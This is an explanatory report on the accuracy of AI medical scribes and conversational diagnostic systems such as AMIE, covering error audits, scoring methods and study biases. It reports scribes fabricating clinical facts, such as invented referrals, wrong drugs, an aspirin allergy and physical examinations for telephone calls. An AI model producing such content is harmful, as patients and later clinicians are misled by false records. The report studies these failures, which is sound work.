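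Of the drafts, 18% had accidental omissions, 11.5% had fabrications, and 9.3% contained real information that the scribe had got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error scored 4 or 5, meaning a serious or imminent risk. One of these drafts left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change in medication, which could matter a great deal to a diagnosis. Another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. About two-thirds of the drafts had no problems.

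If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained an error that serious before editing. The true number could be higher or lower, because the doctors were early adopters and most rated fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for. Nobody compared the drafts with a recording, so a doctor who had forgotten a remark by the end of the day could not have noticed it was missing. The product is from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

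The last step is the doctor's signature, and the typical error here is to sign a draft without correcting its mistakes. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the notes, and doctors had changed nothing in 14.9% of them. In the median note, they changed 9.0% of the words. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which suggests that they have very different ideas of what reviewing a note involves. An unedited note may have been accurate, so these figures don't show how many errors the doctors missed.

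Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every AI scribe vendor seeking a place on its approved list the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the assessors' comments on the 20 vendors that were approved. Nine scribes had fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen had missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one recording, and six of them had done so in both.

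Two recordings per product are too few to estimate how often any one product makes such a mistake, but they do show that the mistakes are not limited to one or two vendors. The vendors also produced the notes on their own premises and only had to declare that they had not edited them. They could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, so the test may well make the products look better than they are.

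The errors had little effect on who was approved. Note accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 available points, or 4%, while having a presence in Ontario counted for 159. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a scribe could have scored zero on it and still been approved.

### Three products and 142 consultations

The most detailed recent audit of AI scribes is *One note in three* (2026), by Fox, Markham and colleagues. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need checking. They used none of Composo's products in the study and published their prompts and all their findings. They did not name the three scribes or publish the full notes, which limits what outsiders can verify.

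None of the 142 consultations involved real patients. Of these, 57 were British GP consultations with actors as patients and 45 were simulated American visits. Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40, 30 of which include planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two of the products received the audio. The third received the transcript and produced two notes per consultation in different formats, which brought the total to 565 notes. Fox and colleagues collected most of the notes in August 2026 and the rest in June.

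Fox and colleagues searched the notes for errors in two stages. First, Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Then Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each checked every remaining candidate against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so. When the two disagreed, a third model decided. This left 618 verified findings, many of them duplicates, which Fox and colleagues estimate represent about 265 distinct errors.

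Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one verified failure. Some failures are partly a product of the test, because the scribes had no access to a patient record and often made up the patient's name or sex, or turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. Without invented identities and dates, the rate is 24.8%. The rate also depends on the choice of consultations, since 43.4% of notes from the British mock consultations had a failure, compared with 18.3% of notes from the scenarios with planted details.

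The largest group of failures involved allergies and medicines. One scribe halved the dose of paracetamol. Another replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The same substitution in the note of the woman with the sore knee would remove the probable cause of her bleeding from the record. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy, so a later doctor might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

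Two of the products wrote up telephone calls as if the doctor had examined the patient. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues found this error in ten consultations but can't give a rate because they don't know how many of the others took place by phone. The error matters because readers treat the Objective part of a note as what a clinician saw or measured, and give it more weight than the patient's own description.

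The third product often left the diagnosis out of the note. In one case the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. The omission occurred in 22 consultations and in both of the product's note formats, so the product's design is a more likely cause than chance. A scribe can also make the opposite error and write a diagnosis nobody stated. Either error leaves an Assessment section that doesn't match what the doctor told the patient.

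Fox and colleagues found one failure that did not fit any category from earlier audits. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica" and chose a wrist brace. Two products recorded the thumb spica as applied. This happened in a single consultation, so they don't know how common it is. But people often correct themselves when they talk, and doctors change their minds aloud about diagnoses as well as splints.

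### How the reviewer's standard changes the error rate

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their results depended on the instruction to the reviewing model. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, with the same evidence and settings. The original, strict instruction was to reject a candidate whenever that was defensible. The new one was to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

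| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards the candidate | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of the same notes judged to have a failure could be about a quarter or nearly all, depending on one instruction. Even with identical strict instructions, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. "One note in three" is best read as the share of notes with errors that a hostile reviewer could not explain away.

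Two checks by doctors suggest that the strict count is too low, although neither end of the range is the true error rate. A physician on the research team confirmed 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician outside the team confirmed 12 of 12. The physician also judged nine candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and the outside clinician judged four others. Neither knew which items the models had rejected, and between them they judged all 13 to be real errors. However, the samples were small, and the two clinicians accepted almost everything they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with any flag.

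The same problem affects published comparisons. Omissions make up 54% to 86% of errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare, and 23.1% in their own. Part of the reason is that a strict reviewer can easily dismiss an omission as unimportant, but not a wrong dose. Fox and colleagues' reviewers confirmed 24.6% of the proposed fabrications and only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. When Fox and colleagues instead counted the share of notes with an omission, as Taylor and colleagues did, they got 15.4%, close to the 18% in California. I would not read much into this similarity, because the two studies differ in almost every other way.

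Vendors' figures are just as sensitive to what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's research team that reduced the flagged share of notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Another vendor scored 90.2% for capturing information, but counted a missing fact as a defect only if it was major or critical. Comparing two products requires the same consultations and the same reviewer, and even that may not be enough. The shares of candidates verified for the best and worst of the three scribes differed by a factor of 4.5 under the strict instruction but only 1.2 under the lenient one, and the two scribes with more errors swapped places.

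### Notes that doctors write themselves

Doctors' own notes contain errors too, but Fox and colleagues had no physician-written notes for comparison. They cite several studies that compared AI and physicians' notes directly. One, by employees and associates of a vendor, found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The physicians' rate is surprisingly high, but doctors may well write down things they saw or already knew but never said aloud, which would look invented to anyone comparing the note with the conversation. If so, the 20% overstates how often doctors make things up.

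The largest comparison tested eleven scribe products and eighteen human note-takers on the same five primary-care cases. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were AI-generated, scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. They used a version of a standard rating scale whose reliability is doubtful. In an earlier study of 220 emergency department notes, two ratings of the same note on the original scale barely correlated. Still, unreliable ratings would normally hide a difference between the groups, so consistently lower scores across eleven products are worth taking seriously.

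Other results are more favorable to the software. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the research, reports that in 710 emergency visits, one commercial AI scribe's notes for adult patients were about as good as those of human scribes. In another study, also affiliated with a vendor, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from LLM-written notes. They judged 1.47% of those sentences to be hallucinations and 3.45% of the transcript sentences to have been wrongly omitted from the notes. After improving its prompts, the team reported fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in human notes. But different reviewers counted the errors in the human notes, so a difference in standards could reverse the result.

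I think current scribes probably make somewhat more errors than a careful doctor with time to write, but many doctors don't have that time. Few of these comparisons show what a tired doctor would have written at the end of a long clinic, which is the note the scribe often replaces.

### What doctors gain

The case for scribes is mostly that they save doctors time and let them pay more attention to patients. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports about 30% less documentation time per outpatient visit in the Dutch-speaking clinic, and immediate improvements in eye contact and listening. It also cites a rollout covering more than 300,000 visits in ten weeks, in which physicians described more meaningful interactions and less work after hours. In an evaluation it cites from several American centres, self-reported burnout fell significantly within 30 days. All these clinics had chosen to adopt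 the tools, without random assignment, so enthusiasm for a new tool could account for some of the improvement.

Randomised evidence is scarcer. Fox and colleagues describe a trial by Lukac and colleagues (2025) that randomised the use of two products and studied physicians' experience over 48,349 visits in the scribe groups. Its data on errors came from surveys rather than an audit of the notes, so it can't show whether saving time made the notes less accurate. AI scribes also don't always save time. In the 710 emergency visits, doctors with the AI scribe spent more time in the notes section than doctors with a human scribe, and typed more of the note themselves.

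A doctor who looks at the patient instead of the keyboard may also notice more, such as pale inner eyelids. This would help diagnosis, but it would not show up in a count of errors in the note, and these studies did not measure it.

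## How a system turns a conversation into a list of diagnoses, and how accurate it is

A diagnostic system interviews the patient itself, whereas an ambient scribe records a conversation led by a doctor. The system therefore has to decide what to ask, when it has enough information and which condition to rank first. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is the best documented example, because its developers have described how it chooses questions and have tested it with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 patients of a Boston clinic by text chat shortly before their appointments.

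### How AMIE chooses its next question

An ordinary chatbot writes each reply straight from the conversation so far. AMIE also keeps working notes that the patient never sees, as described in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg et al., 2025). The notes include a patient profile, which covers the complaint, symptoms reported or denied, past illnesses, medicines, family history and a ranked list of missing information. They also include a draft differential diagnosis, which the LLM starts once it has some basic facts. A separate query to the LLM checks whether AMIE has enough information to offer a reasonable differential. If it doesn't, AMIE asks a question aimed at a gap in the profile or a doubt about the draft differential. It then updates the profile and the differential with the answer and repeats the check.

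For Boston, the notes also held a draft plan for tests and treatment, and each chat ran through five phases:

1. Intake, where AMIE asks for basic details and the reason for the visit.
2. History taking, where its questions come from the draft list and the gaps.
3. Diagnostic validation, where it looks for answers that would separate the leading candidates, then repeats its understanding to the patient and invites corrections.
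4. Assessment, where it presents possible diagnoses as topics to discuss with the doctor.
5. Wrap-up, where it answers questions, and sometimes revises its assessment, until the patient ends the chat.

Suppose the woman with the sore knee had chatted with AMIE before her visit. This exchange is invented, but it follows these steps. She types that she has been tired for two months and gets out of breath on the stairs. The draft list might include heart failure, anaemia, an underactive thyroid, asthma and depression, and the most useful missing facts are those that would tell them apart. AMIE asks about chest pain and swollen ankles. She has neither, so heart failure moves down the list and anaemia moves to the top.

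Anaemia needs a cause, though, and the profile has no information on blood loss, so AMIE asks about her periods. She says they are light, which makes the stomach or bowel a more likely source of any bleeding. The only medicine in the profile is a blood-pressure tablet, so AMIE asks whether she takes any painkillers, including ones she buys without a prescription. When she mentions the daily ibuprofen, AMIE moves a bleeding stomach up its list of diagnoses and now needs to know the colour of her stools.

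The same procedure can miss the ibuprofen. If the draft list had centred on depression, the missing information would have been about sleep and mood, and nothing would have prompted AMIE to ask about painkillers. A doctor can make the same mistake, but may still notice her pale eyelids.

AMIE's medical knowledge comes from Google's general Gemini models, to which the Boston team gave no extra medical training. Saab and colleagues argued that explicit notes give more control over the conversation and track the diagnosis more reliably than one long prompt containing all the instructions, and they report that their own tests supported the design.

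Researchers also compared AMIE with primary care doctors in 105 scenarios played by actors. This version could request photographs of a rash or a heart tracing, unlike the Boston version. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 29 of 32 measures unrelated to images, including diagnostic accuracy. The set-up favoured AMIE because the doctors had to use typed chat and could not see or examine the actors.

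### Scoring a ranked list

Researchers usually score a system's lists of diagnoses by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k listed. Suppose a system lists the correct diagnosis first for two of five patients, third for one, sixth for another, and not at all for the last. Its top-1 accuracy is 40%, its top-3 accuracy 60%, and its top-10 accuracy 80%.

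Top-k accuracy cannot fall as k grows, so a high score for a long list is weak evidence that the list is useful to a busy doctor. It also measures only whether the list includes the right answer. A system gets full credit even if it leaves out a dangerous alternative that the doctor ought to rule out, or adds conditions that would lead to pointless tests.

Accuracy also depends on how many conditions the system can choose from. *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (Tabassum and Kaiser, 2025) reports a top-1 accuracy of 90% and a top-3 accuracy of 100% for a chatbot built on GPT-4o, but the chatbot chose among only 14 conditions. These include iron-deficiency anaemia but not a bleeding stomach, so it could have identified the anaemia of the woman with the sore knee but not its cause.

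### The Boston study

The study ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients who had booked an urgent visit for a single complaint chatted with AMIE from home up to five days before the visit. The clinic then sent the transcript and an automatic summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, to the senior doctor, doctor in training or nurse practitioner due to see the patient.

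Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat, and 98 of those kept their appointment. Of the 14 who dropped out, 12 did so because of technical failures or departures from the study protocol. The other two wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their booking, one a pregnancy and the other a mental health problem, both of which the study excluded.

A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen, with camera and microphone off. Seven specialists in internal medicine took turns. They had instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

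- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the interaction
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to end the session

Straight after the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call to answer concerns and correct any mistakes AMIE had made.

No supervisor stopped a chat, but on three occasions a supervisor spoke to the patient. One asked more about the symptoms to check for an emergency and found none. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

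It is encouraging that no chat was stopped, but a true rate of about 3% could still produce 100 chats in a row without a stop. Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE recognises an emergency. Two of the three remarks concerned this, and in both cases a doctor supplied what was missing. Patients also knew that someone was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from testing AMIE's limits, for instance by arguing with it about things they had read online. The safety record therefore applies to AMIE and an attentive physician together.

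A doctor who watches every chat spends as long on each one as the patient does. Google has also used actors to test g-AMIE, an asynchronous version in which a doctor reviews the assessment before the patient gets any advice.

### How often AMIE's list held the answer

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists read the patient's chart, including later test results and specialists' notes. Without seeing AMIE's output, they settled on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two of them then compared AMIE's list with that diagnosis and counted a match if the list included it or something very close to it.

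| Length of list considered | Cases with a match, out of 98 | Top-k accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis only | 55 | 56% |
| First 2 | 68 | 69% |
| First 3 | 73 | 75% |
| First 5 | 83 | 85% |
| First 7 | 88 | 90% |
| First 10 | 88 | 90% |

The headline figure of 90% counts matches anywhere in a list of seven suggestions. Eight of the 88 matches were close rather than exact, so AMIE listed the actual diagnosis in 80 cases (82%). For roughly one patient in four, the first three suggestions did not include the answer.

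A separate study compared AMIE with the clinicians who treated the patients. Eight internists, working in panels of three, rated the differential diagnoses and plans from both without being told which was which. To hide the source, the researchers had an LLM rewrite all the material in the same style, and they cut each pair of lists to equal length, usually by shortening AMIE's. This only partly worked. The raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses.

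The raters judged the two differentials equally good in 67 of the 98 cases, preferred the provider's in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. When they rated each list separately, they gave a favourable or very favourable score to 90 of the providers' lists and 81 of AMIE's, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of 98 patients is too small to rule out a modest advantage for either.

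Neither the patient nor the provider saw AMIE's plan, so nobody acted on it. The raters found the two sets of plans equally safe, but the providers' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to missing information. AMIE had no medical record or physical examination to draw on, so it had good reason to keep more diagnoses under consideration, and each one tends to lead to another test.

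### Why the 90% may be too high

The clinic gave providers AMIE's list of diagnoses before they made their own. Suppose AMIE put sinusitis first and the doctor, having read the list, recorded sinusitis. The internists who later read the chart would probably accept that diagnosis, and AMIE's answer would count as correct. They had not seen AMIE's list, but whoever wrote the chart probably had. Researchers call this incorporation bias, because the result being tested has become part of the standard used to test it.

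It is hard to say how much this mattered in Boston. In 16 of the 60 surveys that providers returned, they said they had no chance to look at AMIE's material before the visit. In 25 of the other 44, they thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did. Those changes may have been improvements, but they make the provider's diagnosis a poor independent check.

AMIE's list could influence a provider's judgment more easily than the result of a laboratory test or scan. AMIE's accuracy remained high for the 46 patients whose final diagnosis a test had confirmed. It tended to be higher in the 52 cases without a test, though the difference was not significant. AMIE's influence on the diagnosis could explain such a difference, but so could simple complaints, which rarely need a test and may be easier to diagnose. Providers also chose which tests to order after reading the list, so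 AMIE may have influenced the tested diagnoses too. A cleaner design would have had providers write down their own differential before opening AMIE's.

The same problem weakens the finding that AMIE and the providers did about equally well, but here the comparison is biased in both directions. Reading AMIE's list would have made the two sets of answers more alike. But the providers also had all the information AMIE had collected, plus the medical record, and could examine the patient, so AMIE did well to come close.

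The patients also differed from the clinic's usual patients. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study period, but the participants all had English as their main language, an account on the clinic's website and a laptop or desktop computer. The study excluded known pregnancy and mental health complaints. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, while about half the participants were under 50. Rare or complex conditions made up 8% of diagnoses in the study and 21% across all urgent visits. Hormonal and metabolic conditions, including thyroid disease, made up 6% of all urgent visits, but the study had none. The system would probably be less accurate on the clinic's usual mix of patients.

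Halfway through the study, the system became slow, so the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, and the headline figures combine results from both models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work, and one of the two doctors who scored AMIE's lists was a visiting researcher at Google during part of the study.

The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients who chat with AMIE get better diagnoses than those who don't. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, accept that it supports no numerical claim about AMIE's benefit over usual care. As a next step, Google Research announced a randomised trial with Included Health, an American virtual care provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized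 study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

### More questions, more confidence

AMIE saved its notes during each chat, so Brodeur and colleagues could have Gemini 2.5 Pro grade its draft list of diagnoses after every turn. In the 55 chats that ended with the right diagnosis in first place, the list was already more accurate after the first exchange than in the other 43, and it improved from there. In those 43, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the beginning.

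Part of this contrast is built in, because the researchers sorted the chats by how they ended. The more useful finding is that AMIE's stated confidence rose during the chat whether or not it was heading for the right answer, and its uncertainty at the end did not differ significantly between the two groups. A doctor who reads the chat therefore can't use AMIE's confidence to pick out the patients whose list needs a second look. Brodeur and colleagues compare this with premature closure, the habit of settling on a diagnosis too early, and doubt that showing doctors the model's reasoning would improve their diagnoses.

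### Reading a prepared case

Most accuracy figures for medical AI come from written cases, in which someone has already collected the facts. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 such cases, revealing the information in stages. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) reports that the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information, but failed more than 80% of the time when they had to produce a list of possible diagnoses from the early information.

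The Mass General Brigham study's failure rate of more than 80% and AMIE's 90% measure different things. AMIE's list counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis, whereas the Mass General Brigham team judged whether the differential as a whole was appropriate, so a list could pass the first test and fail the second. Marc Succi, the study's corresponding author, told Medical Economics that a poor differential can lead to unnecessary tests, or an hour's delay in treating a stroke, even if the model eventually reaches the right diagnosis. AMIE's less practical and more expensive plans are a milder form of the same problem.

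The team had tested an earlier chatbot on the same cases in February 2023, and Succi sees little improvement in differential diagnoses since then. Models that reason at length before answering did better than the others, but he still rates the best of them as poor.

A study led by Harvard and Stanford researchers seems to point the other way. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) describes how they compared OpenAI's o1-preview with physicians on 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians gave second opinions from the written record on arrival, at first contact with a doctor, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors scored the answers without knowing where they came from. The model matched or beat the physicians at every stage, and its lead was largest on arrival,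 when the least information was available.

The models did worst at the early stage in one study, while in the emergency study a model had its largest lead over doctors at that stage. These results are compatible because the emergency study compared the model with doctors, who also struggle with three lines of triage notes. The model and the physicians all improved as information came in. A model can be better than a doctor at the early differential and still often be wrong.

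The emergency records were real and messy, which answers one common objection to written cases. But someone in the emergency department had already questioned the patient and chosen what to write down. Adam Rodman, who worked on both this study and the Boston trial of AMIE, told Narang that LLMs are good at combining information a doctor has gathered, or at collecting it from a patient in conversation, but not at the rest of the job, such as examining the patient or phoning someone who knows them.

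### Having to ask for the facts

Models lose accuracy when they have to get the facts out of a conversation. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models did far better alone than with members of the public. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) cites CRAFT-MD, a 2024 test that replaced the written case with a simulated conversation. Models that were nearly perfect on exam-style questions did much worse when they had to draw out the information over several turns. *MTDiag* also cites a 2025 review of 39 medical benchmarks, in which models scored up to 90% on knowledge questions and about 45% on tasks closer to practice.

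The largest test on people with real symptoms was *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which 13,917 American users of the Fitbit app described their own complaints to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five interview styles. In one, the user led the conversation, much as with an ordinary chatbot. Two others covered the standard history questions that medical students learn, and the last two let the model choose its own questions.

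The chatbot was significantly more accurate in every style where it led the interview than in the one where the user led, by an average of about 28%. The model was the same throughout, so this is the best evidence so far that much of the accuracy lost in conversation comes from the chatbot not asking questions. Top-5 accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own, a difference that chance could explain.

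AMIE keeps working notes to find the best next question for each patient, but in the Fitbit study a model that chose its own questions did no better than a standard checklist. SymptomAI had no explicit notes like AMIE's, so AMIE's method might still do better. Nobody has yet compared AMIE with a good checklist on real patients. For the woman with the sore knee, any checklist that asked about all her medicines, including non-prescription ones, would have been enough.

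Breda and colleagues also compared the chatbot with doctors in 517 of the conversations. Two family physicians read each transcript and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses, and a third judged all three lists without knowing who had written them. The third physician ranked the chatbot's list best more than half the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The chatbot included the correct diagnosis in its first five when a doctor did not about two and a half times as often as the reverse. Its lead was largest when the doctors were unsure of their own lists.

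However, the doctors worked from an interview that the chatbot had conducted and could not ask their own questions, which is where an experienced doctor might do better. The study counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched what the participant later said a clinician had told them, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported one. Some already had a diagnosis when they began to chat, and may have mentioned facts they knew only because of it. Others saw a clinician after reading the chatbot's list, which could have influenced the visit, as AMIE's may have done in Boston.

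### Scoring the questions as well as the answer

A model can reach the right diagnosis by luck after asking poor questions, and top-k accuracy gives it full credit. Chouayfati and colleagues built MTDiag to detect this. It contains about 1.3 million computer-generated cases, 68,000 from real emergency records and 415 from published reports of unusual illnesses. For each case, software prepares statements in a patient's voice, and an LLM playing the patient answers questions by choosing among them, so it can't invent symptoms halfway through.

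In one example, a patient has had a headache for three weeks because of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if it isn't treated in time. In the first version of the conversation, the model asks about a tender scalp, pain on chewing and changes in vision. The patient says yes to all three, and the model gets the diagnosis right. In the second, the model asks about stress, screen time, water intake and family history, and concludes that the patient has a tension headache. All the questions in the second version fitted the model's first guess, so no answer could have overturned it.

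MTDiag links each symptom and diagnosis to a standard medical code, so software can check such patterns automatically. Each symptom the model asks about earns points based on how common it is in the true disease, from 1.0 if every patient has it to 0.1 if it is very rare. If the total is too low, the model gets no credit even for a correct diagnosis. The scoring also flags anchoring, when all the questions point to a single wrong disease, and premature closure, when the model settles on a diagnosis before asking enough questions. Another index rates how harmful a mistake is, and it counts missing the arteritis as a dangerous delay in care.

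Chouayfati and colleagues have published the cases and the scoring, but not yet results for a range of models. Almost all of the cases are synthetic and cover only 49 diseases, so a good overall score could hide poor performance on the other cases. The simulated patients are also easier to interview than real ones, as in most tests of medical AI.

### Which models the evidence covers

| Work | Model tested | What the model had to work with |
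|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | Its own chats with 98 clinic patients |
| Breda and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Its own chats with app users |
| Mass General Brigham study | 21 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek | 29 written cases, revealed in stages |
| Harvard and Stanford study | OpenAI o1-preview | Written records of 76 emergency patients |
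| Chouayfati and colleagues | No comparison of models yet | Simulated conversations |

Developers have since released stronger models than any of these. The most recent of the four studies with results, from Mass General Brigham, appeared in April 2026. Newer models may well write better early differentials, so the low scores in that study are weak evidence about what the best systems can do now.

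There is less evidence on how well newer models interview patients. Hua and colleagues tested consumer models in July 2026, but with only four scripted patients. Google has built a newer AMIE that holds video consultations, responds to what it sees and hears, and guides patients through a simple physical examination. In a randomised study with actors, clinicians rated it favourably, including on diagnostic accuracy. Such a system could ask the woman with the sore knee to pull down her lower eyelid in front of the camera, but a study with actors can't show whether the system would notice that her eyelid is pale.

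## How an early error reaches the primary diagnosis

A missing or invented fact often makes no difference to the diagnosis. If a note omits one of six signs of pneumonia, the patient will probably still get a chest X-ray. The harm depends on how strongly the fact pointed to the illness and how close the doctor was to a different decision. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how these two factors combine.

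### One lost fact in numbers

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Each finding has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is among people with the disease than among people without it. Updating is then a multiplication:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

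Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* lists pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, among the conditions that doctors are especially likely to miss or diagnose late. In an example with illustrative numbers, a breathless patient has a 5% chance of a clot before the doctor asks any further questions. A swollen calf has a likelihood ratio of 4, and recent immobility, such as a week in bed, has a ratio of 3. The example assumes that the two findings are independent, so their ratios can be multiplied. The doctor orders tests if the chance is above 15%.

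| What reaches the doctor | Odds of a clot | Chance of a clot | Test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen calf and immobility | 0.053 × 4 × 3 = 0.632 | 38.7% | Yes |
| Immobility, with the swelling omitted | 0.053 × 3 = 0.158 | 13.6% | No |
| Immobility and an invented normal leg examination (ratio 0.7) | 0.053 × 3 × 0.7 = 0.111 | 10.0% | No |

One omission is enough to cancel the test. The invented examination lowers the chance only a little further, but it is harder to recover from. A doctor may still ask about the legs if the note doesn't mention them, but has little reason to if it describes them as normal. Two of the scribes that Fox and colleagues audited recorded physical examinations for telephone calls.

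If the note had omitted the immobility instead, the chance would have been 17.4% and the doctor would still have ordered the test. Omitting the swelling changes the decision only if the initial chance is between about 1.4% and 5.6%. Below that range, the patient would not get a test even with both facts in the note, and above it, the immobility alone is enough for the doctor to order one.

Real findings are rarely independent. A broken ankle can cause both the swelling and the week in bed, so together they are usually weaker evidence than a ratio of 12 implies. Few doctors do this arithmetic at the bedside, but they do have a threshold for ordering a test, and a lost fact can leave a patient just below it.

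### Experiments that change the facts

There is little direct clinical evidence of this chain. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, call for studies that follow an error from the visit into the signed note and then into later notes, referrals and orders. No published study appears to trace an error through to a wrong diagnosis. Most of the available evidence comes from experiments in which researchers alter a written or simulated case and see whether the diagnosis changes.

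*Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) reports a test in which a model classified four short, invented descriptions of illnesses with one phrase deleted at a time. Deleting "dry silvery scales peeling off" from the psoriasis description cut the model's probability of psoriasis from 100% to 0.12%. The model instead chose impetigo, a skin infection, with a probability of 99.59%, so its confidence gave no hint that anything was missing. Deleting the itchy rash, the cracked skin or the bleeding made no difference. In the descriptions where several symptoms pointed to the same disease, no single deletion had a noticeable effect. Four invented descriptions can't show how often a lost fact matters, but they illustrate why the number of omissions is a poor guide to harm.

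False evidence can also have a lasting effect on a diagnosis. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, gave nine models the findings from published case reports one at a time. After each finding, a model could wait for more or commit to one of ten diagnoses. In 318 cases, the researchers inserted a finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis, in weak and strong versions. Final accuracy was up to 26.7 percentage points lower with the strong version than with the weak one. The models still gave the wrong diagnosis extra weight after they had received all the true findings. The researchers designed the false findings to mislead, whereas a scribe's error may point in any direction, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to a typical effect.

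Some errors do not change the decision. Jiang and colleagues added background noise to consultations and had the model assign each patient a level of urgency. With steady noise, that level matched the one from the clean recording in more than 90% of consultations, even where the share of unsafe notes had doubled. The noise therefore affected the notes more than the immediate advice, but anyone who later relied on a note could still be misled.

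### Anchoring on the first idea

A doctor can also hear a fact and give it too little weight. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting estimate, and *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* describes it as one way physicians depart from Bayes' rule. If the doctor hears about both the swollen calf and the week in bed but gives each only half its proper ratio, the combined ratio falls from 12 to 3. The estimated chance of a clot is then 13.6%, the same as if nobody had mentioned the calf.

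The best evidence from real patients involves the same disease. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 visits to American veterans' emergency departments by heart failure patients who were short of breath. In 4.1% of the visits, the triage nurse mentioned heart failure when recording the reason for the visit. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors tested for a lung clot in 8.8% of those visits and 13.4% of the others. When they did test, they did so an average of 15.5 minutes later if the nurse had mentioned heart failure.

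The nurses may have had good reason to write "heart failure", since those patients tended to have more severe disease. But about 1% of patients in each group turned out to have a clot within 30 days, so the label does not seem to have been a sound reason to test less. Ly and colleagues can't rule out that patients described the problem as their usual heart trouble, and that this influenced both the nurse and the doctor.

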